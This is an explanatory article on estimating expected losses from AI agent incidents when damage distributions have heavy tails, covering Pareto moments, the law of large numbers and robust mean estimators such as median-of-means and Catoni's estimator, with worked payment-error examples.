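# Estimating expected losses from AI incidents when damage tails may lack finite moments

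## Expected loss, heavy tails and missing moments

Expected loss is the average damage a risk could cause over some period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Insurers use it as the starting point for a premium, and governments and companies use it to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. When losses are frequent and similar in size, as with minor car accidents, a few years of records are enough to estimate expected loss well. Estimation is much harder when a handful of disasters account for most of the damage, because the records may contain none of them. Some models of loss, including some that fit real disaster data well, have no finite average.

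The problem has become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies now let AI systems move money, write software and deal with customers. Insurers have begun to price the damage caused when those systems fail, but nobody has a long record of such damage.

### Frequency and severity

Actuaries usually split expected loss into two parts. Frequency is the number of incidents in a period, and severity is the damage that one incident does. In the collective risk model, as the textbook chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* presents it, the total loss S for a period is the sum of a random number N of severities:

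S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The actuarial exercises in *aggregate loss guided tutorials* add the assumptions that make this model easy to use. For any given number of incidents, the severities are independent and all follow the same distribution, and severity does not depend on how many incidents occur. If exactly n incidents happen, the expected total is then n times the mean severity. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

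expected loss = mean frequency × mean severity.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) make a million payments a year, and the agent gets one in 10,000 wrong. The mean frequency is 100 wrong payments a year. Of every 100 wrong payments, 99 cost $100 each to correct and the other costs $20,100. Mean severity is then 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $20,100 = $300, and the expected loss is $30,000 a year. The $20,100 errors account for two thirds of that loss, but a year with exactly 100 wrong payments has a 37% chance of including none of them. An analyst who had only the records from such a year, with no large error, would estimate mean severity at $100, a third of its true value.

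*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how insurers could cover AI agents, uses nearly the same calculation. It splits frequency into the probability of a failure per unit of use and the amount of use, so expected loss is severity × probability × usage. In the example, the probability is one in 10,000 and the usage is the million payments.

The independence assumption can fail. A fault in a payment system might raise both the number of wrong payments and their size in the same week, and multiplying two separately estimated averages could then give the wrong total. The severity of a single incident can also be hard to determine. In February 2026 an autonomous trading bot called Lobstar Wilde responded to a request for a small donation by sending a social media user its entire holding of a memecoin, a type of cryptocurrency. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally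 Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, values the holding at $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens and valued them at roughly $250,000. The two estimates of the incident's severity differ by a factor of almost two.

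### Moments and the tail index

The mean of a loss is the probability-weighted average of its possible values. For a loss X that cannot be negative, the mean also equals the area under the curve of P(X > x), the probability of losing more than an amount x. If this probability falls too slowly as x grows, the area, and therefore the mean, is infinite.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance between a loss and the mean. The mean and variance are both examples of moments. The moment of order 1+r is the average of the absolute loss, or of its distance from the mean, raised to the power 1+r. Setting r = 1 gives the second moment, which is the variance when distance is measured from the mean. Moments with r between 0 and 1 can be finite even when the variance is not.

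The tail of the loss distribution, meaning the probabilities of very large losses, determines which moments are finite. In the heavy tails considered here, the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as x to the power −a, where a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter when a = 2, but only to a half when a = 1. The tail of a normal distribution eventually falls faster than any such power of x.

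The simplest model with such a tail is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1 (in whatever unit is convenient, say $1,000) it is

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1.

The corresponding density, which gives the relative likelihood of each loss size, is a·x^(−a−1). Multiplying the density by x and integrating from 1 to infinity gives the mean:

mean = a/(a−1), if a is greater than 1.

If a is 1 or less, the integral diverges, so the mean is infinite. The same calculation with x to the power m gives a/(a−m) when m is less than a, and infinity otherwise. A Pareto loss therefore has a finite moment of order 1+r exactly when 1+r is less than a. For example, with a = 1.5, the moment of order 1.4 is finite but the variance is infinite.

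Papers differ in which exponent they quote. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a widely used introduction, gives the exponent of the density, which equals a+1, so its value of 2.1 for the wealth of the richest Americans corresponds to a tail index of 1.1.

Real data seldom follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range. Newman notes that the power law usually holds only above some threshold, and that choosing the threshold takes judgement. He also warns that other skewed distributions can look similar, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed and all moments are finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use a looser definition of a power-law tail, in which P(X > x) equals x^(−a) times a factor that changes very slowly as x grows. Moments of order below a are still finite and those of order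 above a are still infinite, but the slow factor determines whether the moment of order exactly a is finite. Roch's lecture notes, *Laws of large numbers*, give an example in which P(X > x) is 1/(x·(log x)²) for large x. The tail index is 1, yet the mean is finite, at about 3.7, whereas a Pareto distribution with a = 1 always has an infinite mean.

### What the law of large numbers guarantees

We trust averages because, by the law of large numbers, the average of n independent losses from one distribution approaches that distribution's mean as n grows. How far we can trust them depends on which of three ranges the tail index falls in.

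If a is above 2, the variance is finite, and the variance of the average is the variance of one loss divided by n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average misses the mean by more than t is at most the variance of one loss divided by n·t². The typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of records halves it.

If a is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Roch proves that the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, so the average still converges. But the law doesn't give a rate of convergence, and Chebyshev's inequality can't provide one when the variance is infinite. A rough calculation shows how slow convergence can be. On average, one loss in n exceeds n^(1/a), so the largest of n losses is typically about that size and adds about n^(1/a) ÷ n to the average. Halving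 the largest loss's contribution takes eight times as many records when a = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many when a = 1.1.

The average of a moderate-sized sample also usually understates the true mean, because most such samples contain too few of the rare large losses. A few samples contain an enormous loss and overstate the mean badly. A Pareto loss with a = 1.1 has a mean of 11, but about 93% of losses are smaller than 11. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a similar figure, 92%, for the power law behind the "80/20" rule (the rule of thumb that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth). Taleb concludes that, with tails this thick, averages converge too slowly to be of much practical use, even where convergence is guaranteed.

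If a is 1 or less, a Pareto loss has an infinite mean, so the average does not converge to a finite value. Simple calculations with ordinary random variables can produce models of this kind. Chen and Wang give the example of 1/U, where U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds x with probability 1/x, so it is a Pareto variable with a = 1.

Roch proves that, for non-negative losses with an infinite mean, the average grows without limit as records accumulate. The proof first caps each loss at some value M. The capped losses have a finite mean, so their average converges to it, and the average of the uncapped losses can never be lower than the capped average. Because the uncapped mean is infinite, the capped mean grows without limit as M rises, so the uncapped average must eventually exceed any fixed number. For a Pareto loss with a = 1, the capped mean is 1 plus the natural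 logarithm of M, or 14.8 when M is a million and 21.7 when M is a billion.

The sample average can grow slowly enough to look stable. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. Yet Roch shows that for large n, the average over n plays is typically close to the base-2 logarithm of n, or very roughly 10 dollars after a thousand plays and 20 after a million. Someone who watched the average between the 500th and 1,000th plays might well conclude that it had settled, unless a very large prize came up.

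A sample average is always finite because it is calculated from a finite number of finite losses, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains that, with an infinite mean, the average can differ enormously from one sample to the next. Chen and Wang conclude that a finite sample average cannot rule out an infinite-mean model. They defend such models, even though the money in the world is finite, because the models fit many loss records better than the alternatives do, with estimated tail indices below 1 for several kinds of disaster.

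Expected loss is incident frequency multiplied by mean severity, so if mean severity is infinite, expected loss is infinite at any positive frequency. A safeguard that halves the number of incidents then does not change the expected loss, but it is still valuable because it roughly halves the yearly chance of a loss above any very high amount.

### How much of the expected loss the worst incidents carry

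When the mean is finite, we can calculate how much of it comes from the worst incidents. Let p be a fraction of incidents, such as one in a thousand, and let t be the loss that only this fraction exceeds. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and tail exponent a, t^(−a) = p, so t = p^(−1/a).

The incidents above t contribute to the mean the integral of x·a·x^(−a−1) from t to infinity, which is a/(a−1) × t^(1−a). Dividing by the whole mean, a/(a−1), leaves t^(1−a). Substituting for t gives

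share of expected loss from the worst fraction p = p^(1−1/a).

Newman derives the same formula for wealth, where a tail index of 1.1 means that the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of the total. The table below shows the formula's result for the worst one in a thousand incidents, alongside the other quantities. The median is the loss that half of all incidents exceed.

| Tail index a | Median loss | Mean loss | Variance | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
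|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | infinite | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | infinite | 53% |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | infinite | not defined | no finite total to divide |

The median hardly changes between the first row and the last, while the mean rises from 1.5 to infinity, so we can learn little about the expected loss from typical incidents. When the tail index a is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the mean, which is 11 at a = 1.1 and 21 at a = 1.05.

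The formula does not apply when a is 1 or less, because the total in the denominator is infinite. Bouchaud, in *Power-laws in economy and finance*, notes that when the tail index of wealth is below 1, a few individuals hold a finite fraction of all wealth however large the population becomes, whereas above 1 the richest person's share shrinks towards zero. If losses had a tail index below 1, the few worst incidents would likewise still make up a substantial part of the total damage however long the record grew.

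Even when the mean is finite, a record of ordinary length can miss the losses that make up most of it. If a = 1.1 and the record has 500 incidents, the chance that it contains none of the worst one-in-a-thousand losses is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. Those losses make up 53% of the expected loss, so without them the record's average will tend to be around 5 when the true mean is 11, and nothing in the record would show that the average is too low.

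Losses from AI misuse and accidents may have heavy tails because people can easily copy one faulty or malicious system many times, many businesses depend on the same few suppliers (Trout and colleagues attribute over 80% of deployments to three providers), and one agent's error can set off errors in others that act on its output. This hypothesis still has to be tested against loss data. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, write only that the losses "could become heavy-tailed", and they report that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents had not yet caused a major loss.

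## Truncation, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator when the variance is finite

A plain average gives every recorded loss the same weight, so a single enormous loss can change it greatly. Several estimators of the true mean limit this effect. Statisticians understand them best when losses have a finite variance, which for a power-law tail requires a tail index a above 2. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) describes this case as "now well understood".

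The results below assume n independent losses from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. "Log" means the natural logarithm.

### What a guarantee with failure probability δ means

A guarantee for an estimator consists of an error bound and a failure probability δ. For every distribution in a stated class, the estimate differs from μ by more than the bound in at most a fraction δ of samples of size n. The guarantee describes the procedure before any data arrive, so δ isn't the probability that one particular estimate is wrong.

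Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prefer guarantees of this kind to the traditional average squared error, because a few very large errors can make the average misrepresent the typical error. Small values of δ matter most when an analyst makes many estimates. An insurer that estimates mean severity for 50 classes of business can set δ = 0.001 for each to have a 95% chance that all 50 error bounds hold. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, makes the same argument about choosing among many statistical models.

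For the sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality supplies the guarantee. Setting its limit on the chance of an error above t, σ²/(n·t²), equal to δ and solving for t gives

error of the sample mean ≤ σ/√(nδ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

With n = 1,120 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.94σ. It is proportional to 1/√δ, so making failure 100 times rarer makes the bound ten times larger.

Catoni proved that Chebyshev's inequality is almost exact for the worst finite-variance distributions. Suppose a quantity is zero except about once in 1.12 million records, when it is 1,058σ above or below zero with equal chance. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ². A sample of 1,120 records has about a 0.1% chance of containing one of these extreme values, and if it does, the average moves by 1,058σ/1,120, or 0.94σ.

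The sample mean does far better on normally distributed data, where its error is at most

σ·√(2·log(2/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the same n and δ this is 0.117σ, an eighth of Chebyshev's figure. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by only 37%, because the logarithm grows slowly. Lugosi and Mendelson call an estimator sub-Gaussian if its error is at most a constant L times σ·√(log(2/δ)/n). No estimator can improve on that rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The sample mean isn't sub-Gaussian over all finite-variance distributions, but several other estimators are.

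### The trimmed mean

The oldest remedy is to limit the influence of the most extreme records. It is difficult to choose the threshold for "extreme" because the same records would both set the threshold and enter the average. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that avoids this overlap by splitting the data into two halves of n records each. It works as follows.

1. Choose the fraction to trim at each end, 16·log(8/δ)/(3n).
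2. Sort the first half of the records, and read off the upper and lower thresholds that cut off this fraction at each end.
3. Take the second half, pull any record beyond a threshold back to that threshold, and average the results.

Pulling records back introduces a bias, since large losses now count for less than their true size. A finite variance limits that bias, because a small fraction of the distribution in the tails can contribute only a limited amount to the mean. The benefit is that the adjusted records lie within fixed limits, so their average concentrates tightly around its own mean. The chosen fraction keeps both errors in proportion to σ·√(log(8/δ)/n), and their total is at most 9 times that quantity with probability at least 1 − δ.

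The factor of 9 makes the trimmed mean's bound large. Splitting 1,120 records gives n = 560 in each half. With δ = 0.001, the procedure trims 8.6% (about 48 records) at each end, and its bound is 1.14σ, which is larger than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average of all 1,120 records. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as records accumulate, so more data would not change which one is smaller. The trimmed mean's bound is smaller only when δ is below about 0.00066.

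Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved that the ordinary trimmed mean is also sub-Gaussian without splitting the data. It discards the k largest and k smallest records, with k equal to log(4/δ) rounded up, and averages the rest. For δ = 0.001, k is only 9, but the general error bound is about 1.54σ at n = 1,120. They obtain nearly the best possible constant if the losses have slightly more than two finite moments, but acknowledge that the constants in the conditions are large.

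### Median-of-means

Median-of-means divides the records into k blocks of m records each, without regard to their values, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. One enormous loss can distort the average of its block, but it moves the median only slightly. The median can be far from μ only if at least half of the block averages are far from μ too.

Lugosi and Mendelson's proof starts with the average of one block, which has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least k/2 of the blocks do. Because the blocks are independent, the number that miss is at worst like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. We expect at most k/4 misses, so the median fails only if there are at least k/4 more than that. Hoeffding's inequality,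 which limits how far such a count can stray from its expected value, bounds the probability of this by e^(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8·log(1/δ) makes the failure probability equal to δ. Since m = n/k, the error bound 2σ/√m becomes

σ·√(32·log(1/δ)/n).

Chebyshev's inequality alone gives a poor dependence on δ, but the proof uses it only to show that each block's mean is close to the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The estimator fails only when many blocks are wrong at once, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

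In the example, 8·log(1,000) is 55.3, which rounds up to 56 blocks of 20 records. The error bound is 2σ/√20, or 0.45σ, and it fails with probability at most e^(−7), about 0.0009, which is just under the required 0.001. This is about half of Chebyshev's bound, and the median-of-means estimator doesn't require σ.

Part of the remaining error bound comes from the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the failure probability. An exact binomial calculation shows that 40 blocks of 28 records would be enough, with a bound of 0.38σ. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, give another proof that allows a larger error in each block, which a block is much less likely to exceed. Their version needs only log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, so the example would use 7 blocks of 160 records, with a bound of 0.43σ. Theory therefore gives little reason to prefer 56 blocks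 to 7, although the two choices can produce very different estimates from the same data.

Median-of-means is also less accurate than the sample mean on ordinary samples. Lugosi and Mendelson report that, for losses with a finite third moment, the variance of the estimate approaches π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the sample mean if the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. An analyst would then need about 57% more records to match the sample mean's typical accuracy. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, cite this large variance as the reason median-of-means is not recommended in practice, even though they prove it optimal up to constant factors in a stronger sense than the usual worst case.

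### Catoni's estimator

Catoni's estimator keeps all the records together and reduces the influence of each one smoothly as its distance from the centre grows. The sample mean is the value y at which the differences X₁ − y, X₂ − y and so on add up to zero. Catoni replaces each difference by a function of it that grows much more slowly. The estimate is the value of y that solves

ψ(s(X₁ − y)) + ψ(s(X₂ − y)) + … + ψ(s(X_n − y)) = 0,

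where s is a scale that the analyst sets. One suitable choice for ψ, called the influence function, is

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary records count nearly as they would in a plain average. Far from zero, ψ(x) grows only logarithmically. It is 0.92 at x = 1, 8.5 at x = 100 and 13.1 at x = 1,000.

The shape of ψ is what makes the proof work. For any trial value y, call the left-hand side of the equation R(y). Because e raised to the power ψ(x) never exceeds 1 + x + x²/2, the mean of e^R(y) is at most

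[1 + s(μ − y) + s²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2]^n.

This expression contains only the mean and the variance, so the higher moments can be infinite without harming the argument. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ) then gives an upper limit on R(y) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At a certain y slightly above μ, that limit is zero. R falls as y rises, so the solution must lie below that y. A mirror-image argument gives a lower limit. Each side can fail with probability δ, so the two-sided bound has failure probability 2δ:

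error ≤ σ·√(2·log(1/δ)/(n − 2·log(1/δ))), with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

For n = 1,120 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.112σ, with a failure probability of 0.002. Setting δ = 0.0005 lowers the total failure probability to 0.001 and raises the bound only to 0.117σ. Catoni's estimator thus guarantees, for every distribution with a given finite variance, almost exactly the bound that the formula above gives for the sample mean on normal data.

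van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, show how little room for improvement is left. They derive the best influence function by optimisation, where Catoni had proposed one directly. In the example their bound, again at failure probability 0.002, is 0.1114σ against Catoni's 0.1118σ.

The drawback is that the scale s depends on σ. In the example the best s is about 0.11/σ, so the logarithm starts to noticeably reduce the influence of losses at distances of around nine standard deviations. Someone who knows only an upper limit on the variance can use it in place of σ², both to set s and in the bound. Overstating σ by a factor of two therefore doubles the bound. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Lugosi and Mendelson consider it generally unrealistic to assume that σ is known, and the assumption is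 even less realistic for a new class of losses such as those from AI agents.

Catoni gets around this problem by adapting a method of Lepski's. The analyst assumes a series of possible variances, computes an estimate and an interval for each, and takes the middle of the smallest interval that is consistent with all the larger ones. This roughly doubles the error bound. In an example with 500 records, Catoni shows that the bound does not grow too large even when the analyst knows σ only to within a factor of 100 in either direction.

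### Lee and Valiant's estimator

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, gave a three-step estimator that keeps the best constant without requiring σ to be known.

1. Compute a median-of-means estimate from log(1/δ) blocks, and call it c.
2. Give each record a discard fraction proportional to its squared distance from c, up to a maximum of 1, and choose the constant of proportionality so that the fractions add up to log(1/δ)/3.
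3. Shrink each record's distance from c by its discard fraction, average the shrunken distances, and add the result to c.

For δ = 0.001, the procedure starts from 7 blocks and discards a total weight of 2.3 records out of 1,120. The factor of one third corrects for skewness. Lee and Valiant explain it with a rare event that happens k times in n records. The number k approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. That distribution is skewed, so the interval of plausible means is centred close to k − log(1/δ)/3, and an estimator that ignored this would lose accuracy on one side.

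The error is at most σ·√(2·log(1/δ)/n) multiplied by a factor that approaches 1. The constant √2 is the best possible, and the result requires only a finite variance. Earlier methods that reached this constant needed either a known variance or a bound on the kurtosis (the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance). This matters for power laws because those with a tail index above 2 but no higher than 4 have a finite variance and an infinite fourth moment.

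At n = 1,120 and δ = 0.001, the main term is 0.111σ. Lee and Valiant prove that the extra factor tends to 1 as δ and log(1/δ)/n approach zero, but they don't give its value at any particular sample size. Van Parys and Zwart point out that not knowing σ weakens the bound through this factor. Catoni's bound, by contrast, has an explicit value for any n above 2·log(1/δ).

### The same 1,120 records under each method

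In the payments example from the previous section, one error in 100 costs $20,100 and the rest cost $100, so the mean is $300 and σ is about $1,990. Suppose an analyst has 1,120 recorded errors, of which 11 are large, the most likely number. The table gives each method's proved bound at two failure probabilities, and its estimate from this sample when set for δ = 0.001. Catoni's row assumes the analyst knows σ and uses a total failure probability of δ.

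| Method | Needs σ? | Bound at δ = 0.001 | Bound at δ = 0.01 | Estimate (true mean $300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | no | 0.94σ | 0.30σ | $296 |
| Trimmed mean, thresholds from half the data | no | 1.14σ | 0.98σ | $100 |
| Median-of-means | no | 0.45σ (56 blocks) | 0.38σ (40 blocks) | $100 |
| Catoni | yes | 0.12σ | 0.10σ | $277 |
| Lee and Valiant | no | main term 0.11σ | main term 0.09σ | $256 |

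At δ = 0.01 the plain average has a tighter proved bound than median-of-means, because 1/δ is 100 while 32·log(1/δ) is 147. The two quantities are equal at a δ of about 0.006, whatever the number of records, so median-of-means has the tighter bound only when the analyst wants a failure probability below that.

In the last column, there are 56 blocks and 11 large errors, so at least 45 blocks contain no large error. The median is therefore exactly $100, which omits two thirds of the expected loss. The estimate is off by $200, still within the guaranteed bound of 0.45σ, or about $890. With 7 blocks of 160, the same method would usually return either $225 or $350, depending on which blocks the large errors fell into. The trimmed mean with thresholds from half the data also returns $100, because 48 records lie above its upper threshold and the large errors are too few to raise it.

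These methods treat unusually large and unusually small records alike, but losses have a long tail on one side only, so limiting the influence of extremes tends to lower the estimate of mean loss. In this example, Catoni's estimator and Lee and Valiant's are lowered much less because they reduce the influence of records only ten standard deviations from the mean by a smaller amount. The sample mean is the best of the five estimators here, and its error would exceed $200 in only about one sample in 800.

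If one of the $100 records were actually a $2 million error, the sample mean would rise from $296 to $2,082. Catoni's estimate, with the same scale s, would rise from $277 to $413, and median-of-means would stay at $100. Whether this stability is an advantage depends on how often such errors occur, which the sample can't establish. If they occur about once in 1,120 records, the sample mean is close to the truth and the other two estimates are far too low. If they occur once in a million records, they add about $2 to the true mean, and the sample mean is too high by a factor of nearly seven.

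### Why the analyst has to choose δ first

All of these alternatives to the sample mean depend on δ, which sets the number of blocks, the fraction to trim, Catoni's scale and the weight that Lee and Valiant discard. Two analysts with the same data but different values of δ will therefore report different estimates. A smaller δ requires more protection against freak samples. In median-of-means, for example, this means using more and smaller blocks, each less likely to contain a rare large loss.

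Devroye and colleagues proved that no estimator can be sub-Gaussian, with a fixed constant L, over a wide range of δ for the full class of finite-variance distributions. This rules out the convenience of a single estimate whose error bound holds at every δ. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified version in which, for any L of at least 50, no estimator can meet the sub-Gaussian bound at both of two specified values of δ. These values are extreme. With L = 50, the larger is about 0.0005 and the smaller has more than 600,000 zeros after the decimal point. The simplified theorem therefore establishes the principle but is little help to an analyst choosing between 0.01 and 0.001.

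The proof compares two cases in which the records are counts of a rare event. The expected total over the n records is 1 in the first case and a large number c in the second. Given an observed total of c, any particular spread of events across the records has the same probability in both cases, so the spread does not help to tell them apart. A total of c is typical in the second case, so an estimator that meets its bound at the larger δ must usually return a mean near c/n when it occurs. The estimator will then usually do the same when the first case produces a total of c. But the variance is much smaller in the first case, so the permitted error is too, and an estimate near c/n breaks the bound. This happens rarely, but still more often than the smaller δ allows.

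Extra knowledge about the distribution can remove the conflict. Devroye and colleagues construct a single estimator that works for a wide range of δ if σ lies between two known limits, with an error bound proportional to the ratio of the limits. They also construct such estimators for distributions that are symmetric about the mean, which losses rarely are, and for distributions whose higher moments satisfy a known bound. If the third moment is finite, Lugosi and Mendelson show that median-of-means can use a number of blocks proportional to √n for any δ. Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar result for the trimmed mean when slightly more than two moments are finite, but their theorem requires at least about 1.3 million records.

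Setting s = √(2/n)/σ in Catoni's estimator removes its dependence on δ. The error bound then grows in proportion to 1 + log(1/δ), faster than the square root of the logarithm but far slower than 1/√δ. With 1,120 records and a failure probability of 0.002, the bound is 0.168σ, compared with 0.112σ for the version tuned to that probability. For an insurer with a believable upper limit on σ, that is a modest increase in exchange for reporting one estimate that does not depend on δ.

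### Error bounds in units of an unknown σ

All the bounds above are multiples of σ, which can be very large compared with the mean. For a Pareto loss with a = 3, σ is 0.58 times the mean, so a bound of 0.45σ is about 26% of the mean. With a = 2.1, the same bound is about 98% of the mean, and even Catoni's 0.112σ is 24%. With a = 2.01, Catoni's bound reaches 79% of the mean. The theorems hold in all three cases, but the bounds on dollar error become less useful as the tail index approaches 2.

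The analyst also cannot estimate σ from the same records and use the result to compute a margin of error. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, stress that no one can calculate an interval from a bound that contains an unknown σ. They cite Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that, for any rule that turns data into a finite interval, there are finite-variance distributions for which the interval has almost no chance of containing the mean. One of the paper's practical examples is an insurance portfolio with extremely rare catastrophic claims, where most samples contain no such claims and therefore give a small estimate of σ.

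Hammouda and colleagues measure the difficulty by, roughly, the share of the variance that comes from losses moderate enough to show up in a sample of size n. Multiplying n by this share gives an effective sample size, which determines how short a valid interval can be. In the payments example with δ = 0.001, the share is 1 with 1,120 recorded errors but only 0.01 with 500, which gives an effective sample size of 5. The share falls because 500 recorded errors have a 0.7% chance of including none of the $20,100 ones, seven times the permitted failure probability. To use these intervals, an analyst has to assume a minimum value for the share, which Hammouda and colleagues prove cannot be obtained from the data.

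## What can be guaranteed when the variance is infinite

The error bounds for median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the other methods above are all multiples of σ, so they are useless when the tail index is 2 or below, because σ is then infinite. Weaker guarantees hold if the losses have a finite moment of order 1 + r for some r between 0 and 1. For a Pareto loss with tail index a, that moment is finite for any r below a − 1.

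*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) proves guarantees of this kind for two estimators, the truncated mean and median-of-means. The bound for the truncated mean depends on the raw moment u (of the losses themselves), and the bound for median-of-means depends on the central moment v (of their distances from the mean). Raising either moment to the power 1/(1+r) gives a value in dollars, and when r = 1, v^(1/(1+r)) is σ.

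Most of the figures below come from one example. Severity follows a Pareto distribution with a = 1.75 and a minimum loss of $1,000, so the mean is $2,333. The analyst has 1,120 records, uses r = 0.5 and wants a failure probability of 0.001.

### The truncated mean with a growing threshold

The truncated mean counts any record above a threshold as zero and averages the results. The threshold for record number t is

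B_t = (u·t/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+r)),

so it rises as records accumulate. Bubeck and colleagues' bound is

error ≤ 4·u^(1/(1+r))·(log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)),

and it can fail with probability δ on each side of the mean.

Counting losses above a threshold B as zero biases the estimate downward. Any loss x above B is less than x^(1+r)/B^r, so these losses contribute at most u/B^r to the mean. Raising B therefore reduces the bias, but it also makes the estimate fluctuate more.

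Raising B also admits larger losses, which makes the average fluctuate more. For a loss x up to B, x² is at most x^(1+r)·B^(1−r). The truncated losses therefore have a variance of at most u·B^(1−r), even though the original losses have an infinite one. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean, then gives a fluctuation of at most

√(2u·B^(1−r)·log(1/δ)/n) + B·log(1/δ)/(3n).

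If the threshold B grows in proportion to n^(1/(1+r)), the bias limit and both of these terms shrink at the same rate. The bias would dominate if B grew more slowly, and the fluctuation would dominate if it grew faster.

Bubeck and colleagues give each record its own threshold because they study decisions made while data are still arriving. An analyst who has all the records can apply the last threshold to each of them, and the same calculation then gives a constant of about 2.75 instead of 4.

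In the example, the threshold rises from about $20,000 for the 100th record to $102,000 for the last. The procedure discards about five records on average, half of them among the first ten. The guaranteed error is about $2,770, which is more than the mean, and reducing it to a tenth of the mean would take about 1.9 million records. Truncation lowers the estimate by only about 6% on average. The guaranteed error is much larger because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution with the same moment.

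A larger r makes the bound tighten faster as records are added, but it also raises u, which grows without limit as r approaches 0.75. With 1,120 records, r = 0.5 is close to the best choice, but with 1.9 million, r = 0.7 gives a tighter bound than r = 0.5.

Bubeck and colleagues point out that truncating around zero is arbitrary. Adding a fixed $10,000 investigation cost to every incident would make estimation no harder, but it would increase u and more than triple the bound. Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces*, avoid this problem by first estimating the mean from a few records, then pulling distant records back to a threshold around that estimate. Their bound depends on v, and its leading constant for r = 0.5 is about 3.3.

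### Median-of-means and the best possible rate

Median-of-means, the median of several block averages, works here without any change to its construction. Lugosi and Mendelson give the following bound for 8·log(2/δ) blocks:

error ≤ 8·v^(1/(1+r))·(12·log(1/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The finite-variance proof needs only one change. Chebyshev's inequality no longer applies to a block average, so Bubeck and colleagues prove a substitute: an average of m records misses the mean by more than η with probability at most 3v/(m^r·η^(1+r)). They first bound the chance that at least one record lies more than m·η from the mean. They then apply Chebyshev's inequality to the records within that distance, which have a finite variance. Choosing η so that this bound equals 1/4 ensures that most blocks are accurate, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

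Lugosi and Mendelson also state a lower bound. For any estimator, some distribution with central moment v produces an error above v^(1/(1+r))·(log(2/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)) with probability at least δ. The power of n is the same in both bounds, so median-of-means attains the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator's worst-case error over the whole class can shrink faster as n grows. The constants differ widely, so in the example the guarantee is about $9,800 and the lower bound about $550.

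The plain average's error bound depends on n in the same way. It is (3v/(δ·n^r))^(1/(1+r)), or about $58,000 in the example. Bubeck and colleagues describe a two-valued distribution for which this bound is too large only by a constant factor, roughly four when r = 0.5. However, when r = 0.5, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the plain average's bound by more than 21 but raises the median-of-means bound by only 26%. Robust estimators therefore protect against freak samples, but their error does not shrink any faster as records accumulate.

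The number of records needed to reduce the error bound by a factor of c grows by a factor of c^((1+r)/r):

| r | Pareto tail index must exceed | Bound proportional to | Records needed to halve the bound | Records needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
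| 0.1 | 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

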